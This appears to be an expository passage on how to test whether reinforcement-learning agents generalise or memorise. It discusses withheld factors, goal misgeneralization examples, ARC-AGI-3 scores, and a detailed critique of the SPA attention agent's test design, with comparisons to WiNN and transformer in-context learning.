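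Agents can also learn a substitute goal that matches the reward only roughly. In a maze of keys and chests, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

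More varied training can teach agents to pursue the reward itself rather than its usual location. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it much more reliably, though moved coins were then rare in training rather than withheld. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provides a stricter test, in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner. Agents kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

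### A grid of two factors

Moving the coin tests one rival rule. A more systematic approach is to list the factors that vary and decide which values to withhold. Suppose the objects in a game come in five shades, numbered from 1 (palest) to 5 (darkest), and have between three and seven sides. When the agent sees an object, it must press a button as many times as the shade number plus the number of sides, so a triangle of shade 1 takes four presses. There are 25 kinds of object:

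| Shade | Triangle | Square | Pentagon | Hexagon | Heptagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | C | – | – | – |
| 2 | – | – | – | C | – |
| 3 | I, C | I | I | I | I |
| 4 | – | – | – | – | C |
| 5 | O | O | O, C | O | O |

Each letter marks the five kinds of object that one design withholds from training. Design I withholds a shade inside the trained range, and design O one outside it. Design C withholds five combinations of shade and shape, but every shade and every shape still appears in training.

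Three agents handle this task differently. The storing agent remembers the right number of presses for each kind of object it has met. The averaging agent does the same, but for a missing kind it averages the answers for the trained kinds on either side in the grid, or copies the nearest answer if only one side has a trained kind. The adding agent counts the object's sides and adds the shade number.

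| What the experimenter withholds | Kinds removed | Agents that pass | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual pictures only | 0 | Storing, averaging, adding | The agent doesn't depend on exact pictures |
| A shade inside the range (I) | 5 | Averaging, adding | It copes with values between familiar ones |
| Scattered combinations (C) | 5 | Averaging, adding | It doesn't need a stored answer for every pairing |
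| Everything except shade 1 and the triangles | 16 | Adding | It can combine factors that it has never seen vary together |
| A shade outside the range (O) | 5 | Adding | Its rule holds at least one step beyond familiar values |

The storing agent passes a test on new pictures even though it has memorised all 25 answers, because such a test rules out memorising individual examples but not kinds.

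Failures are harder to interpret in the more demanding designs. Suppose an agent trains only on objects of shade 1 and on triangles. Adding shade and sides then gives the same answers as the formula

$$\text{shade} + \text{sides} + (\text{shade} - 1)(\text{sides} - 3),$$

because the last term is zero for every object in training. For a square of shade 2, addition gives 6 and the longer formula gives 7. An agent that had learned the longer formula would fail the test with a rule just as general as addition, much as the coin agents did.

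Kirk and colleagues describe the same strict design with friction and gravity. During training, one of the two stays at 1 while the other ranges from 0.5 to 1, and the test sets both to 0.5. They also point out that a new value can be inside or outside the training range only if the factor has an order, as shades do and game modes do not. They expect values inside an ordered range to be the easiest test, followed by new combinations of unordered values, then values outside an ordered range. New unordered values should be the hardest, and they see no reason to expect standard methods to handle them.

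Kirk and colleagues' main criticism of purely seed-based benchmarks is that an experimenter can't choose which combinations of factors to withhold from training, because the generator accepts only a seed. To measure one factor, the experimenter would have to label the generated levels or go into the generator's code. Otherwise it is hard even to confirm that a test level contains a new combination. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 21 used seed-based generation, though many of those also had settings that an experimenter could control. Labelling alone would not have been enough for CoinRun, because the coin was always in the same position relative to the end of the level.

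### Memory tasks at new sizes

In *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*, Fortunato, Tan, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) tested interpolation and extrapolation on 13 tasks that require memory. Agents trained on a small and a large version of each task. The held-out tests used a medium version for interpolation and an extra-large version for extrapolation. In one task, the agent sees a digit and later must indicate where on the screen it appeared among three others. The delay ranged from 4 to 128 seconds in training, was 16 or 64 seconds in the medium version, and ranged from 132 to 256 seconds in the extra-large version.

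Both held-out sets also changed what the agent saw. In the digit task, agents trained on the digits 0 to 4 and were tested on 5 to 9. The table gives results for the best agent, which could store and look up events from the current episode. The average is scaled so that 0 is random play and 100 is human performance, and the other rows are raw rewards.

| | Training | Medium | Extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|
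| Average over 13 tasks | 92.9 | 56.2 | 52.6 |
| Remembering which way to look for each image | 50.0 | 40.0 | 74.3 |
| Human on the same task | 50.0 | 40.0 | 75.0 |
| Finding an invisible goal in an empty arena | 13.04 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Human on the same task | 4.90 | 1.70 | 0.30 |
| Random play on the same task | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

In the image task, the agent was almost perfect with images it had never seen, so it had learned a general way of pairing images with directions. In the empty arena, it did far better than people during training but little better than chance in the test.

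The average loss is 37 points in the medium version and only 4 points more in the extra-large version. If size were the main difficulty, the agent should have done much worse outside the trained range of sizes than inside it. The new objects and locations are a more likely cause, but no held-out set changed them alone, so the experiment can't confirm this. In the arena tasks, the goal was always in the north-west or south-east quarter during training and in one of the other two quarters during the test. An agent that had learned to search only the trained quarters would score about as badly as this one did. It would have learned a shortcut based on location, like the agents that went to the corner for cheese.

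The researchers took the held-out scores from the point when the training reward peaked. This avoids choosing a point for its high test scores, but it probably inflates the training score slightly.

### From generated levels to human-designed ones

Instead of choosing factors to withhold, an experimenter can test agents on levels from a different source altogether. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, wrote level generators for four arcade-style games and gave agents a new level in every episode. They then tested the agents on 30 generated levels at the highest difficulty and on five levels that people had designed. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the maximum, for whichever training method suited each game best:

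| Game | Hard generated levels | Human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63 | 45 to 76 |
| Zelda | 66 | 11 to 47 |
| Boulderdash | 28 | 10 to 20 |
| Frogs | 57 | 0 |

In Frogs, the player has to cross roads and rivers to reach a goal at the top of the screen. Agents that trained only on the hardest levels learned nothing. When the difficulty rose after each win and fell after each loss, agents learned to win 57% of the hard generated levels, but they never won a human-designed one. In Solarfox, where the player has to collect gems and avoid bullets, performance was almost as good on human-designed levels as on generated ones. That result comes from a single trained agent, whereas the other games had four.

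To see whether human-designed levels differed from generated ones, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 hard levels per game and reduced each to a point on a two-dimensional map. All five human-designed Boulderdash levels lay far from the generated ones, and the Solarfox levels fell within the generated clusters. Both results fit the agents' scores. In Frogs, one human-designed level starts with a river in the bottom row, which the generator never produces. The other four lie close to a cluster of generated levels, yet the agents failed on those too, and Justesen and colleagues could not say exactly why. A two-dimensional map discards most of the detail in a level, so two levels can be close together on it and still differ in something the agent relies on.

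These results are useful to anyone who wants agents to play human-designed levels, but they are less informative about memorising. The Frogs agents won more than half of the new levels from the generator, so they were not relying on memorised levels. They had learned something that worked across the generator's levels and failed on others, but nobody can tell what it was without labelled factors.

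### Withheld transition rules

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) tests agents on rules withheld from training, whereas new colours, sizes and layouts leave an environment's rules unchanged. The environment is a row of 32 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step the agent flips one cell, and then all the cells update together. A cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The agent sees the row but not the rule, which stays the same throughout an episode. The agent succeeds if it gets every cell to 0 within 32 steps.

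Pan trained seven types of agent on one set of rules and tested them on 30 others. Every type succeeded less often on the withheld rules (3.6% to 5.6%) than on the trained ones (6.2% to 8.2%). Each type had 20 training runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The drop is still poor evidence of memorising. The agents failed more than nine times out of ten on rules they had practised, so they can't have stored many working solutions. A gap also can't exceed the training score when the lowest possible score is zero. An agent that succeeded 8% of the time in training and never in the test would have a gap of only 8 points.

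Pan's further experiments suggest that the agents had not learned the task. Two types of agent trained on one rule at a time. Under rule 204, every cell keeps its value, so an agent can always win within 32 steps by flipping each 1 to 0. Both types still had a success rate of 0% after training on this rule alone. Under rule 0, every cell becomes 0 whatever the agent does, and both types scored 100%. The average success rate therefore depends heavily on which rules are in a set.

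The withheld rules may also be harder. Pan classes 22 of the 30 as chaotic, meaning that they produce irregular patterns that are hard to control. For comparison, Pan tested a planner that knows the true rule and tries 512 random action sequences before each move. It succeeded 18.7% of the time in the main evaluation. In a smaller run on the withheld rules alone, it won 2 of 30 episodes, and none of the 22 with chaotic rules. The planner is not trained, so it cannot have memorised any rules. If it really does worse on the withheld rules, their difficulty must explain part of the agents' drop as well, but two wins are too few to say how much. A fairer comparison would use trained and withheld rules on which the planner does equally well.

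Pan also tested a program that keeps a list of candidate rules and updates each rule's probability after every step. It succeeded 27.3% of the time on the trained rules and 20.2% on the withheld ones. This drop of 7 points is more than twice that of any learning agent, although the program stores no solutions and did much better than the agents on both sets. Part of the drop may have occurred because the list contained only the trained rules in some runs.

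### Withheld games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, withholds whole games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. It has to act to find out what the cells represent and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions it takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time, and 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as they did.

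Most of the entrants are large language models. Scores on the semi-private games, which the organisers do not publish, have risen quickly. Zeng and colleagues report that the best verified score rose from 0.51% at launch to 7.78% in July, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a special test set-up, and the winner of a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition had scored 72.56%.

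These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that determines what it can remember and which tools it can use. The 62.7% came from a standard harness that carries forward notes the model saves. With OpenAI's own harness, the same model scored 99.9%, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol from two settings, one that kept the model's earlier reasoning available and one that condensed long histories. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by placing it inside a larger agent system.

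A model can't have memorised the solution to a game that was absent from its training, so if the semi-private games have stayed secret, high scores on them are strong evidence of a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules. A low score is not good evidence of memorising, because the same trained model can score 62.7% or 99.9% depending on what it can carry forward during the test.

Results on the public games are weaker evidence, because designers can study those games while building a harness. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on them without changing any weights, by having models write each game's mechanics as a program and check the program's predictions against what happened. They also used a second model to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the higher score.

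## An image-choice experiment with frozen weights and adapting attention

When a large language model plays ARC-AGI-3, it is hard to tell how much of its score comes from earlier training and how much from learning during the test. The two are easier to separate in a much smaller experiment, where only one part of the agent could change after testing began.

In *Selective particle attention*, Blakeman and Mareschal (2022; first version 2020) describe an agent that chooses between photographs and shifts its attention when the rewards change. They included a separate test phase so that the agent could not succeed by remembering particular images, and concluded that the benefit of their attention mechanism carries over well to unseen images. The agent's test scores partly support this conclusion. The comparison with an agent that lacks the mechanism is much weaker evidence, because that agent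 would have done worse even if it had recognised every new image.

### Three categories and a moving target

The photographs come from Caltech 101, a collection of 101 object categories with roughly 40 to 800 images each. The experimenters draw three categories at random, such as leopards, faces and soccer balls, and make one the target. On each trial the agent sees one image from each category and picks one. It receives a reward of 1 for picking the target and 0 otherwise. After every 50 trials the target changes at random, and the agent is not told.

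Training lasted 200 blocks of 50 trials, or 10,000 trials. Memorising was a real possibility, because the average training photograph must have come up at least 12 times even in the largest category, and at least 250 times in a category of 40 photographs. The test phase had ten blocks, or 500 trials, and used new photographs from the same three categories.

The agent has three parts. The first is VGG-16, a convolutional network already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. It turns each image into 512 feature maps, which are grids showing how strongly a visual pattern is present at each place. The second part multiplies each map by an attention value between 0 and 1. The third is a value network that uses the weighted maps to predict the reward for choosing that image. The agent picks the image with the highest predicted reward on 80% of trials and picks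 at random on the other 20%.

VGG-16 never changes. The value network learns during training and is frozen during the test, while the attention values, which are the agent's adaptive state, keep changing in both phases.

The experiment uses this design because networks relearn slowly. If the target moves from soccer balls to faces, an ordinary agent has to adjust its weights gradually through backpropagation, the standard training method, which overwrites what it learned about soccer balls. An agent that can strengthen some features and weaken others may be able to switch quickly without changing its weights. Blakeman and Mareschal took the idea from research on selective attention in the brain.

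### How the agent finds useful features

Nobody tells the agent which features matter. If each of the 512 maps is either useful or not, there are 2⁵¹² possible selections, far too many to try. The agent instead uses a particle filter, which keeps 250 guesses, called particles, and revises them after every trial using the new evidence. Each particle is a list of 512 ones and zeros marking each map as useful or not.

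It begins by redrawing a small share of the particles to favour whichever maps are most active in the current input. Let $\bar f_k$ be the average activity of map *k*. A redrawn particle includes that map with probability $p_k$, where

$$v_k = \frac{\bar f_k}{\sum_j \bar f_j}, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{\tau_{BU} v_k}}{\max_j e^{\tau_{BU} v_j}}.$$

The most active map always gets a probability of 1. The constant $\tau_{BU}$, set to 10 here, controls how strongly the step favours active maps over quiet ones. Blakeman and Mareschal describe the step as favouring guesses with relatively few features, but with these settings the formula does so only weakly. If the most active map has 2% of all the activity, about ten times an equal share, a completely silent map still gets a probability of $e^{-0.2}$, or about 0.82. Most of the narrowing down must therefore come from the rewards.

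Rewards come in next. For each particle *i*, the agent uses that particle's own selection as its attention values, $A^i$, and works out what reward it would have predicted. It compares the prediction $V(s; A^i)$ with the reward *R* that it actually received, and gives the particle a weight:

$$\delta_i = \big(R - V(s; A^i)\big)^2, \qquad w_i \propto e^{-\tau_{TD}(\delta_i - \min_j \delta_j)}.$$

The constant $\tau_{TD}$ was also 10. If the agent picks a soccer ball and earns 1, a particle that predicted 0.9 has an error of 0.01, and one that predicted 0.1 has an error of 0.81. The second particle's weight is then $e^{-8}$ times the first's, or about one three-thousandth of it.

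The filter then draws 250 particles from the old ones with replacement, in proportion to their weights, so accurate guesses multiply and poor ones disappear. The new attention value of a map is the share of particles that include it, scaled so that all 512 values add up to one:

$$\bar x_k = \frac{1}{250}\sum_{n=1}^{250} x_k^n, \qquad A_k = \frac{\bar x_k}{\sum_j \bar x_j}.$$

When the target changes from soccer balls to faces, the agent at first picks another soccer ball and earns nothing. Particles that predicted a high reward for that choice have a large error, while those that predicted a low reward survive. Attention can therefore shift within a few trials. Redrawing some particles on every trial helps because copying old guesses can't produce new ones.

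### Results over 20 sets of categories

Blakeman and Mareschal compared this agent, which they call SPA, with a version whose attention values all stay at 1/512. They also ran an "ideal observer", a simple program that picks the most recently rewarded category. Like SPA, both chose at random 20% of the time.

The researchers ran the experiment on 20 sets of three categories, with five random seeds for each set. SPA earned more than the equal-attention agent on every set, in both training and test. On leopards, faces and soccer balls, its scores stayed close to the ideal observer's in both phases. The attention values changed reliably whenever the target did, but they were not the same each time a category became the target again. The researchers think the values also depend on the first few images of a block and on the previous block's target.

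SPA did best in training on leopards, faces and soccer balls, the set with the most detailed published curves, so those curves show a favourable case. It did worst on cups, chandeliers and cellphones. In the best set, a handful of feature maps were much more active than the rest, and the average distance between the categories, measured on VGG-16's 512 average activities, was nearly twice as large as in the worst set. SPA's performance therefore seems to have depended partly on how far apart VGG-16 placed the categories before the agent had earned any reward.

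The near-ideal test scores are decent evidence against the crudest kind of memorising. If the value network had worked like the lookup table in the apple task, with one entry per training photograph, its predictions for new photographs would have been arbitrary, and following the target would have been very hard. Some part of the system must have treated new leopards much like old ones, but we can't tell from the scores which part it was.

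SPA also used feedback on all 500 test trials, so its test score does not come from a zero-shot test. In the doctoral thesis *Understanding Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humans and Machines*, which contains an earlier account of SPA, Blakeman (2021) writes that efficient behaviour in a new situation depends on learning quickly from it and on transferring existing knowledge. Blakeman warns that the two are hard to tell apart except in zero-shot transfer, which involves no feedback. By that standard, SPA's test score mixes transfer with new learning.

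### What was new about the test images

The experimenters withheld only photographs from training. The test used the same three categories, payoffs and block length, and each category had been the target in about 67 of the 200 training blocks. This is equivalent to testing new pictures of familiar kinds in the grid of shades and shapes, and an agent can pass by storing one answer for each kind.

In small categories, the test photographs soon stopped being new because they were repeated. The test uses 500 images from each category, so if a category has only 40 photographs in total, each held-out photograph must appear more than 12 times on average. This probably matters little, because the filter updates a single set of attention values after every trial and can't store a separate record of each photograph.

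The features from VGG-16 are a bigger complication. Blakeman and Mareschal point out that their task used none of the images on which VGG-16 was trained. They add that reusing those images might have made the task easier, because VGG-16 had already learned to tell ImageNet's categories apart. But new photographs can still belong to categories that VGG-16 had learned. The standard list of 1,000 ImageNet categories on which it trained includes leopard, soccer ball, cup and cellular telephone. The agent therefore began with features already trained on human-labelled images to separate leopards from soccer balls. This overlap can't explain why some sets were harder than others, since the best and worst sets each have two of their three categories on the list.

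Whether an image counts as new thus depends on which part of the system you mean. Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020), in *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, measured how much this can matter. They distinguished things that are new to a task from things that are new altogether. A hammer is new to the task for someone who has only hit nails with it and now uses it to split lumber, and new altogether for someone who has never held one.

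The task is a simplified version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. A network sees three symbols in a row, then two of the same three in a second row, and must supply the missing one. In one version it draws the answer, and in another it chooses from four options. The researchers used 100 symbols and withheld up to 97 of them from training on the task.

They trained the encoder, the part that turns a picture into a short list of numbers, in two ways. In the pretrained version, it first practised compressing and redrawing all 100 symbols, including those withheld from the task, and was then frozen. In the joint version, it learned together with the rest of the network and only ever saw the training symbols. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on withheld symbols when 85 of the 100 were kept out of training:

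| Network | How it answers | Encoder pretrained on all symbols | Encoder trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent Symbol Binding Network | Draws | 99 | 1 |
| Emergent Symbol Binding Network | Chooses | 99 | 100 |
| Neural Turing Machine | Draws | 2 | 0 |
| Neural Turing Machine | Chooses | 66 | 82 |
| LSTM | Draws | 1 | 0 |
| LSTM | Chooses | 67 | 70 |

Every network in the table got at least 99% of its training problems right. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network, the researchers' own design, stores the encoded pictures in a memory. The part that works out the rule handles only the tags attached to those pictures, so the rule can't depend on what a symbol looks like. The Neural Turing Machine has a memory without this separation, and the LSTM is a standard recurrent network with no external memory.

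When the Emergent Symbol Binding Network had to draw the answer, it scored 99% with earlier exposure to the withheld symbols and 1% without it, presumably because the drawing part had never learned to produce symbols it hadn't seen. Earlier exposure made no difference when the network only had to choose the answer. Pretraining didn't help the other two networks either, and they chose slightly or clearly better with a jointly trained encoder. Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training produced encodings better suited to the task. All these networks learned from correct answers instead of rewards, but the point about encoders doesn't depend on that.

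SPA's pretraining probably matters more than the encoder's did in the choosing version of the symbol task, even though SPA also only chooses images and never draws them. In the symbol task, the right answer is always a picture the network has just seen, so it only has to match identical pictures. SPA has to treat two different photographs of soccer balls as the same sort of thing, which is much of what VGG-16 learned from ImageNet. Earlier training could also explain some of the test results of language models whose training text may have contained the questions.

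### A comparison agent that cannot follow the target

The equal-attention agent's weights and attention values stay fixed during the test, even though the target keeps changing. If the same three photographs appear on the first and last trials, the agent will choose among them with the same probabilities, whatever rewards it has earned in between.

Blakeman and Mareschal do not work out what such an agent should score, but their settings are enough to calculate it. Suppose that its value network recognises every unseen photograph perfectly, and that at the end of training it happened to value soccer balls most. It picks the soccer ball on the 80% of trials when it follows its predictions and on a third of the random ones. Its expected reward per trial is

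$$0.8 + \frac{0.2}{3} \approx 0.87 \;\text{ if soccer balls are the target,} \qquad \frac{0.2}{3} \approx 0.07 \;\text{ if they are not.}$$

Each category is the target a third of the time on average, so the agent's expected reward is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{13}{15} + \frac{1}{15} + \frac{1}{15}\right) = \frac{1}{3}.$$

An agent that picks at random on every trial also earns a third on average, as does every agent that can't change. If such an agent picks the three categories with probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, its average over equally likely targets is $(q_1 + q_2 + q_3)/3$, which is always a third because the probabilities add up to one. Its expected score therefore doesn't depend on how well it recognises new images.

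With only ten test blocks, actual scores will vary around this figure. The agent should earn about 113 out of 500 if its favourite category is the target in two blocks, and about 233 if that category is the target in five. This variation comes from the order of the targets, not from how well the agent recognises photographs.

SPA's win on all 20 sets in the test phase therefore shows that its attention kept following the target after the weights were frozen. It is not evidence that SPA generalises to new images better than an agent without attention, because the test could not measure what the other agent could recognise.

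The comparison was fairer in the training phase, where the equal-attention agent could still follow the target by changing its weights, and SPA beat it on all 20 sets there too. The second experiment in the same paper was also fairer, because all the agents kept learning throughout. It used a simple video game in which the agent moves a block left and right to catch falling objects. Only one shape gave a reward, and the rewarded shape changed after 1,000 of the 2,000 episodes. SPA started to improve earlier than the others, improved faster and finished with the highest reward. The equal-attention agent showed little sign of learning. An agent that attended to a fixed random selection of features did better, so part of SPA's advantage may come from having fewer inputs. SPA also beat an agent with self-attention, a common mechanism that learns where to attend through backpropagation.

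The game is good evidence that SPA's kind of attention helps an agent learn and adapt. It is weaker evidence about memorising, because there was no phase with frozen weights. In another version, every catch earned a reward and all the objects had the same shape and colour, which changed halfway through. SPA's score dipped slightly and soon recovered. This tested SPA on a kind of object withheld until then, but the weights could change during the recovery.

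### The principle of unchanged optimality

The trouble with the frozen comparison is an instance of a more general problem. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, argue that a test of generalisation makes sense only if some single policy is optimal in every training and test environment. Write $R_\theta(\pi)$ for the return of policy π in environment θ. The principle requires a policy π* such that

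$$R_\theta(\pi^*) = \max_{\pi} R_\theta(\pi) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

Supervised learning nearly always meets this condition, because a picture of a dog has the same correct label in the training set and the test set. The condition also holds when the background textures in CoinRun change, since the best move stays the same. It can fail when an experimenter varies gravity in a simulated robot's world and the robot observes only the current positions and velocities of its joints. Those readings don't reveal the strength of gravity, so if low and high gravity call for different movements, no policy that relies on the current readings alone can be optimal in both.

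In the image task, θ is the target category, which can't be inferred from the three photographs, just as gravity can't be inferred from joint positions. A policy whose only input is the photographs can be perfect when soccer balls are the target and fail when faces are. Irpan and Song note that even when the principle fails, some policy will have the best average over all environments, and that this may be good enough in practice. In this task, however, every fixed policy has the same average reward of one third, so choosing by average doesn't help.

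They describe two ways to restore the principle. The experimenter can tell the agent what θ is, which is usually impractical, or let the policy use the history of the agent's observations and actions, from which the agent can work out θ. In the image task, this history has to include the rewards. SPA's attention values are a compressed record of recent rewards, and recurrent and transformer agents can keep such a record in their memory. With this record, one policy can do well in every block. SPA's test therefore satisfied the principle, at least roughly, while the equal-attention agent's test violated it.

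### Is the "ideal observer" a ceiling?

Blakeman and Mareschal use the ideal observer as a measure of the best possible performance, though it learns more slowly than its name suggests. After a switch, it continues to choose the old target because that was the last category rewarded. It discovers the new target only by choosing it at random, which has a 1 in 15 chance of happening on each trial. The search takes 15 trials on average if it isn't cut short, and in about 3% of blocks the observer doesn't find the new target within the 50 trials.

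An agent that remembers failures can do much better. Choosing the target is always rewarded, so a single unrewarded choice of the old target proves that the target has moved to one of the two remaining candidates. The agent tries one, and if that choice is also unrewarded, the target must be the other. The table compares the expected rewards in a block after the target has moved, when every agent chooses at random 20% of the time. These figures, like those for the equal-attention agent, were calculated from the published settings and are not experimental results.

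| Agent | Expected reward in 50 trials |
|---|---|
| Knows the target from the start | 43.3 |
| Eliminates categories that fail to pay | 42.1 |
| Repeats the last rewarded category ("ideal observer") | 31.7 |
| Cannot change, averaged over targets | 16.7 |

An agent could thus match the ideal observer and still miss about a quarter of the reward available to an agent that works by elimination. Without random choices, the difference would be larger. The eliminating agent would miss 1.5 rewards per switch on average and earn 48.5, while the ideal observer would stick to its first successful category and earn nothing whenever the target was a different category.

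SPA can learn from failures, because an unrewarded choice counts against every particle that predicted a reward, so in principle it could score higher than the ideal observer. Its near-optimal scores are therefore less impressive than the term suggests, although recognising new photographs well enough to nearly match the ideal observer is still an achievement.

The lack of a true ceiling also makes SPA's weaker results hard to interpret. If it earns 25 rewards per block on cups, chandeliers and cellphones, it might recognise the objects well but take too long to notice that the target has moved, or it might notice at once but confuse cups with chandeliers. Total reward doesn't separate these explanations, but reporting the score at each position within a block would help. An agent that switches slowly but recognises everything should approach 0.87 per trial by the end of a block, while one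 that confuses the categories should level off lower.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

At least three parts of the system could account for SPA's success on new photographs. VGG-16 may already have grouped them by category, the value network may have learned something general in training, or the particle filter may have learned what it needed during the test. Four further tests would help distinguish these explanations, and none requires a new algorithm.

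| Control | What changes in the test | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new photographs | Attention only | How much the agent depends on images it has practised on |
| Attention frozen as well | Nothing | Whether the agent recognises new images without further feedback |
| Untrained value network | Attention only | How much the 10,000 training trials contributed |
| New categories | Attention only | Whether the value network learned more than the original three categories |

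To measure the generalisation gap properly, an experiment could freeze the agent's weights once and then compare its scores on alternating blocks of training and held-out photographs. The difference between the published training and test scores is not a clean measure of this gap, because the weights were still changing during training.

Freezing the attention values while the target moves would repeat the earlier problem, so the experimenter has to keep the target fixed. SPA's attention could first settle on faces using training photographs. The experimenter would then freeze its attention, keep faces as the target, and show the agent only new images. A score near 0.87 would show zero-shot recognition. The equal-attention agent could take the same test with the category it favours as the target, which would show whether its value network recognises new images. If it also scored near 0.87,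 SPA's advantage would come entirely from following the target when it changes.

The untrained network is the control most likely to give a surprising result. If random weights and an active particle filter scored nearly as well as the trained agent, training would have taught the value network little that the test needed, and whether it had memorised its training images would hardly matter. A much lower score would show that training mattered, but not whether the network had learned a rule for using attention or three separate categories.

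A test on new categories would address that. The network would be trained on leopards, faces and soccer balls, then frozen and tested on, say, chairs, butterflies and motorbikes. If the filter could still follow the target, the value network must have learned to use whatever features the agent attends to. A failure would be harder to interpret, because VGG-16 might separate the new categories less well. The experimenters could reduce this problem by choosing training and test sets whose categories are about equally far apart in VGG-16's features. Including some categories missing from the ImageNet list would also show how much the agent relies on VGG-16's earlier training.

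### An attention model tested on unseen rules

A more recent model has been tested with versions of two of these controls. In *Sparks of cognitive flexibility*, Sommers, Thorat and colleagues (2025) built a network that takes in computer-generated scenes and classifies each one by whether it fits a hidden rule, such as "the floor is red". The rule changes after 800 images. The model is called the Wisconsin Neural Network, or WiNN, after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning.

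Like SPA, WiNN uses a pretrained image network that stays frozen. Its context state is a list of 100 adjustable numbers. Attention weights convert these numbers into multipliers for the neurons of the image network, and a readout layer turns the result into a yes or a no. If the first answer is wrong, WiNN adjusts the context state up to 100 times, stopping once the answer is right, and then makes one small change to the attention and readout weights. If the first answer is right, it makes only the small weight change.

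WiNN isn't strictly a reinforcement-learning agent, because it learns by reducing its error against the correct answer, using backpropagation to adjust both its context state and its weights. SPA's filter learns from the reward for the image it chose. For a yes-or-no question, knowing that an answer was wrong also reveals the right one, but in SPA's task an unrewarded choice leaves two possibilities open. The results therefore show what an adapting attention mechanism can do with frozen weights, but not how well it would work with the kind of reward SPA receives.

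In each of ten experiments, the network trained on 12 rules, one for each of three values of four factors: floor colour, wall colour, object colour and object shape. Sommers and colleagues regularly paused training, froze all the weights, let only the context state adapt to a rule over 800 new images, and then scored the network on another 100. This separates adaptation from scoring more clearly than SPA's test, in which every trial served both purposes.

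WiNN was nearly perfect by the later stages on rules from training. The researchers then left parts of it untrained to see which ones this depended on. Leaving the readout untrained made little difference, because the attention weights and the context state could compensate. Leaving the attention weights untrained reduced the scores, and leaving both untrained reduced them severely. The readout has roughly the same role as the value network in SPA, though SPA has no trained attention weights to compensate for a poor value network. A good score with frozen weights therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the part of a network that makes the decision has learned something.

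The network also adapted to rules that it had never trained on, although less well. Some of these rules used a new value of a familiar factor, such as a floor colour that had never been the rule. The network had probably seen that colour before, in scenes where it didn't matter. Other rules combined two familiar ones, such as "the floor is red and the wall is blue". In those tests, half the scenes fitted the whole rule and the other half fitted only one part of it. If the partial matches were split evenly between the two parts, a network that used only the floor colour would be right 75% of the time, so only a score above 75% would show that the network combined the two parts.

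After WiNN had adapted to a combined rule, its context state resembled the states for the two component rules more than those for unrelated rules. Sommers and colleagues take this as a sign that the network reuses what it learned about the component rules. A network that had adapted to only one of those rules might also show some resemblance, so the finding is only suggestive.

With further training, scores on new combined rules rose steadily, while scores on new single values levelled off and slipped slightly after the first few rounds. Letting the image network learn along with the rest slightly improved scores on new images under the rule just practised. However, it worsened the ability to adapt to new rules through the context state alone, possibly because the image network's features had become too specialised for the rules in training.

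## Agents that adapt through memory or context while their weights stay fixed

In both attention models, the experimenters wrote the procedure that updates the agent's adaptive state during the test. In SPA, for example, this procedure is a particle filter. A network can also learn an updating procedure during training. If its weights process past rewards in a useful way, the agent keeps learning from rewards after the weights are frozen.

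### Three ways to carry rewards forward

A recurrent network passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. At step *t* it computes

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, x_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the current observation, $a_{t-1}$ the previous action, $r_{t-1}$ the reward that followed it, and θ the weights. With θ frozen, the hidden state $h_t$ still changes. Because the reward is one of the inputs, the hidden state can hold a record of which actions paid. The agent chooses its next action from $h_t$, so the same picture can lead to different actions after different rewards.

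A transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, instead takes in a stretch of recent history at every step. This stretch is its context, and it may include observations, actions and rewards. The network combines the items in the context through self-attention. Its frozen weights turn the current step into a query *q* and each earlier item *i* into a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all of them lists of numbers. It then computes

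$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i,$$

where *d* is the length of *q*. An item whose key matches the query counts for more in the output.

SPA stores its attention values between trials and adjusts them in response to rewards, whereas a transformer computes the $\alpha_i$ afresh from each input. A transformer with frozen weights can therefore follow a changing target only if its context contains earlier choices and their rewards.

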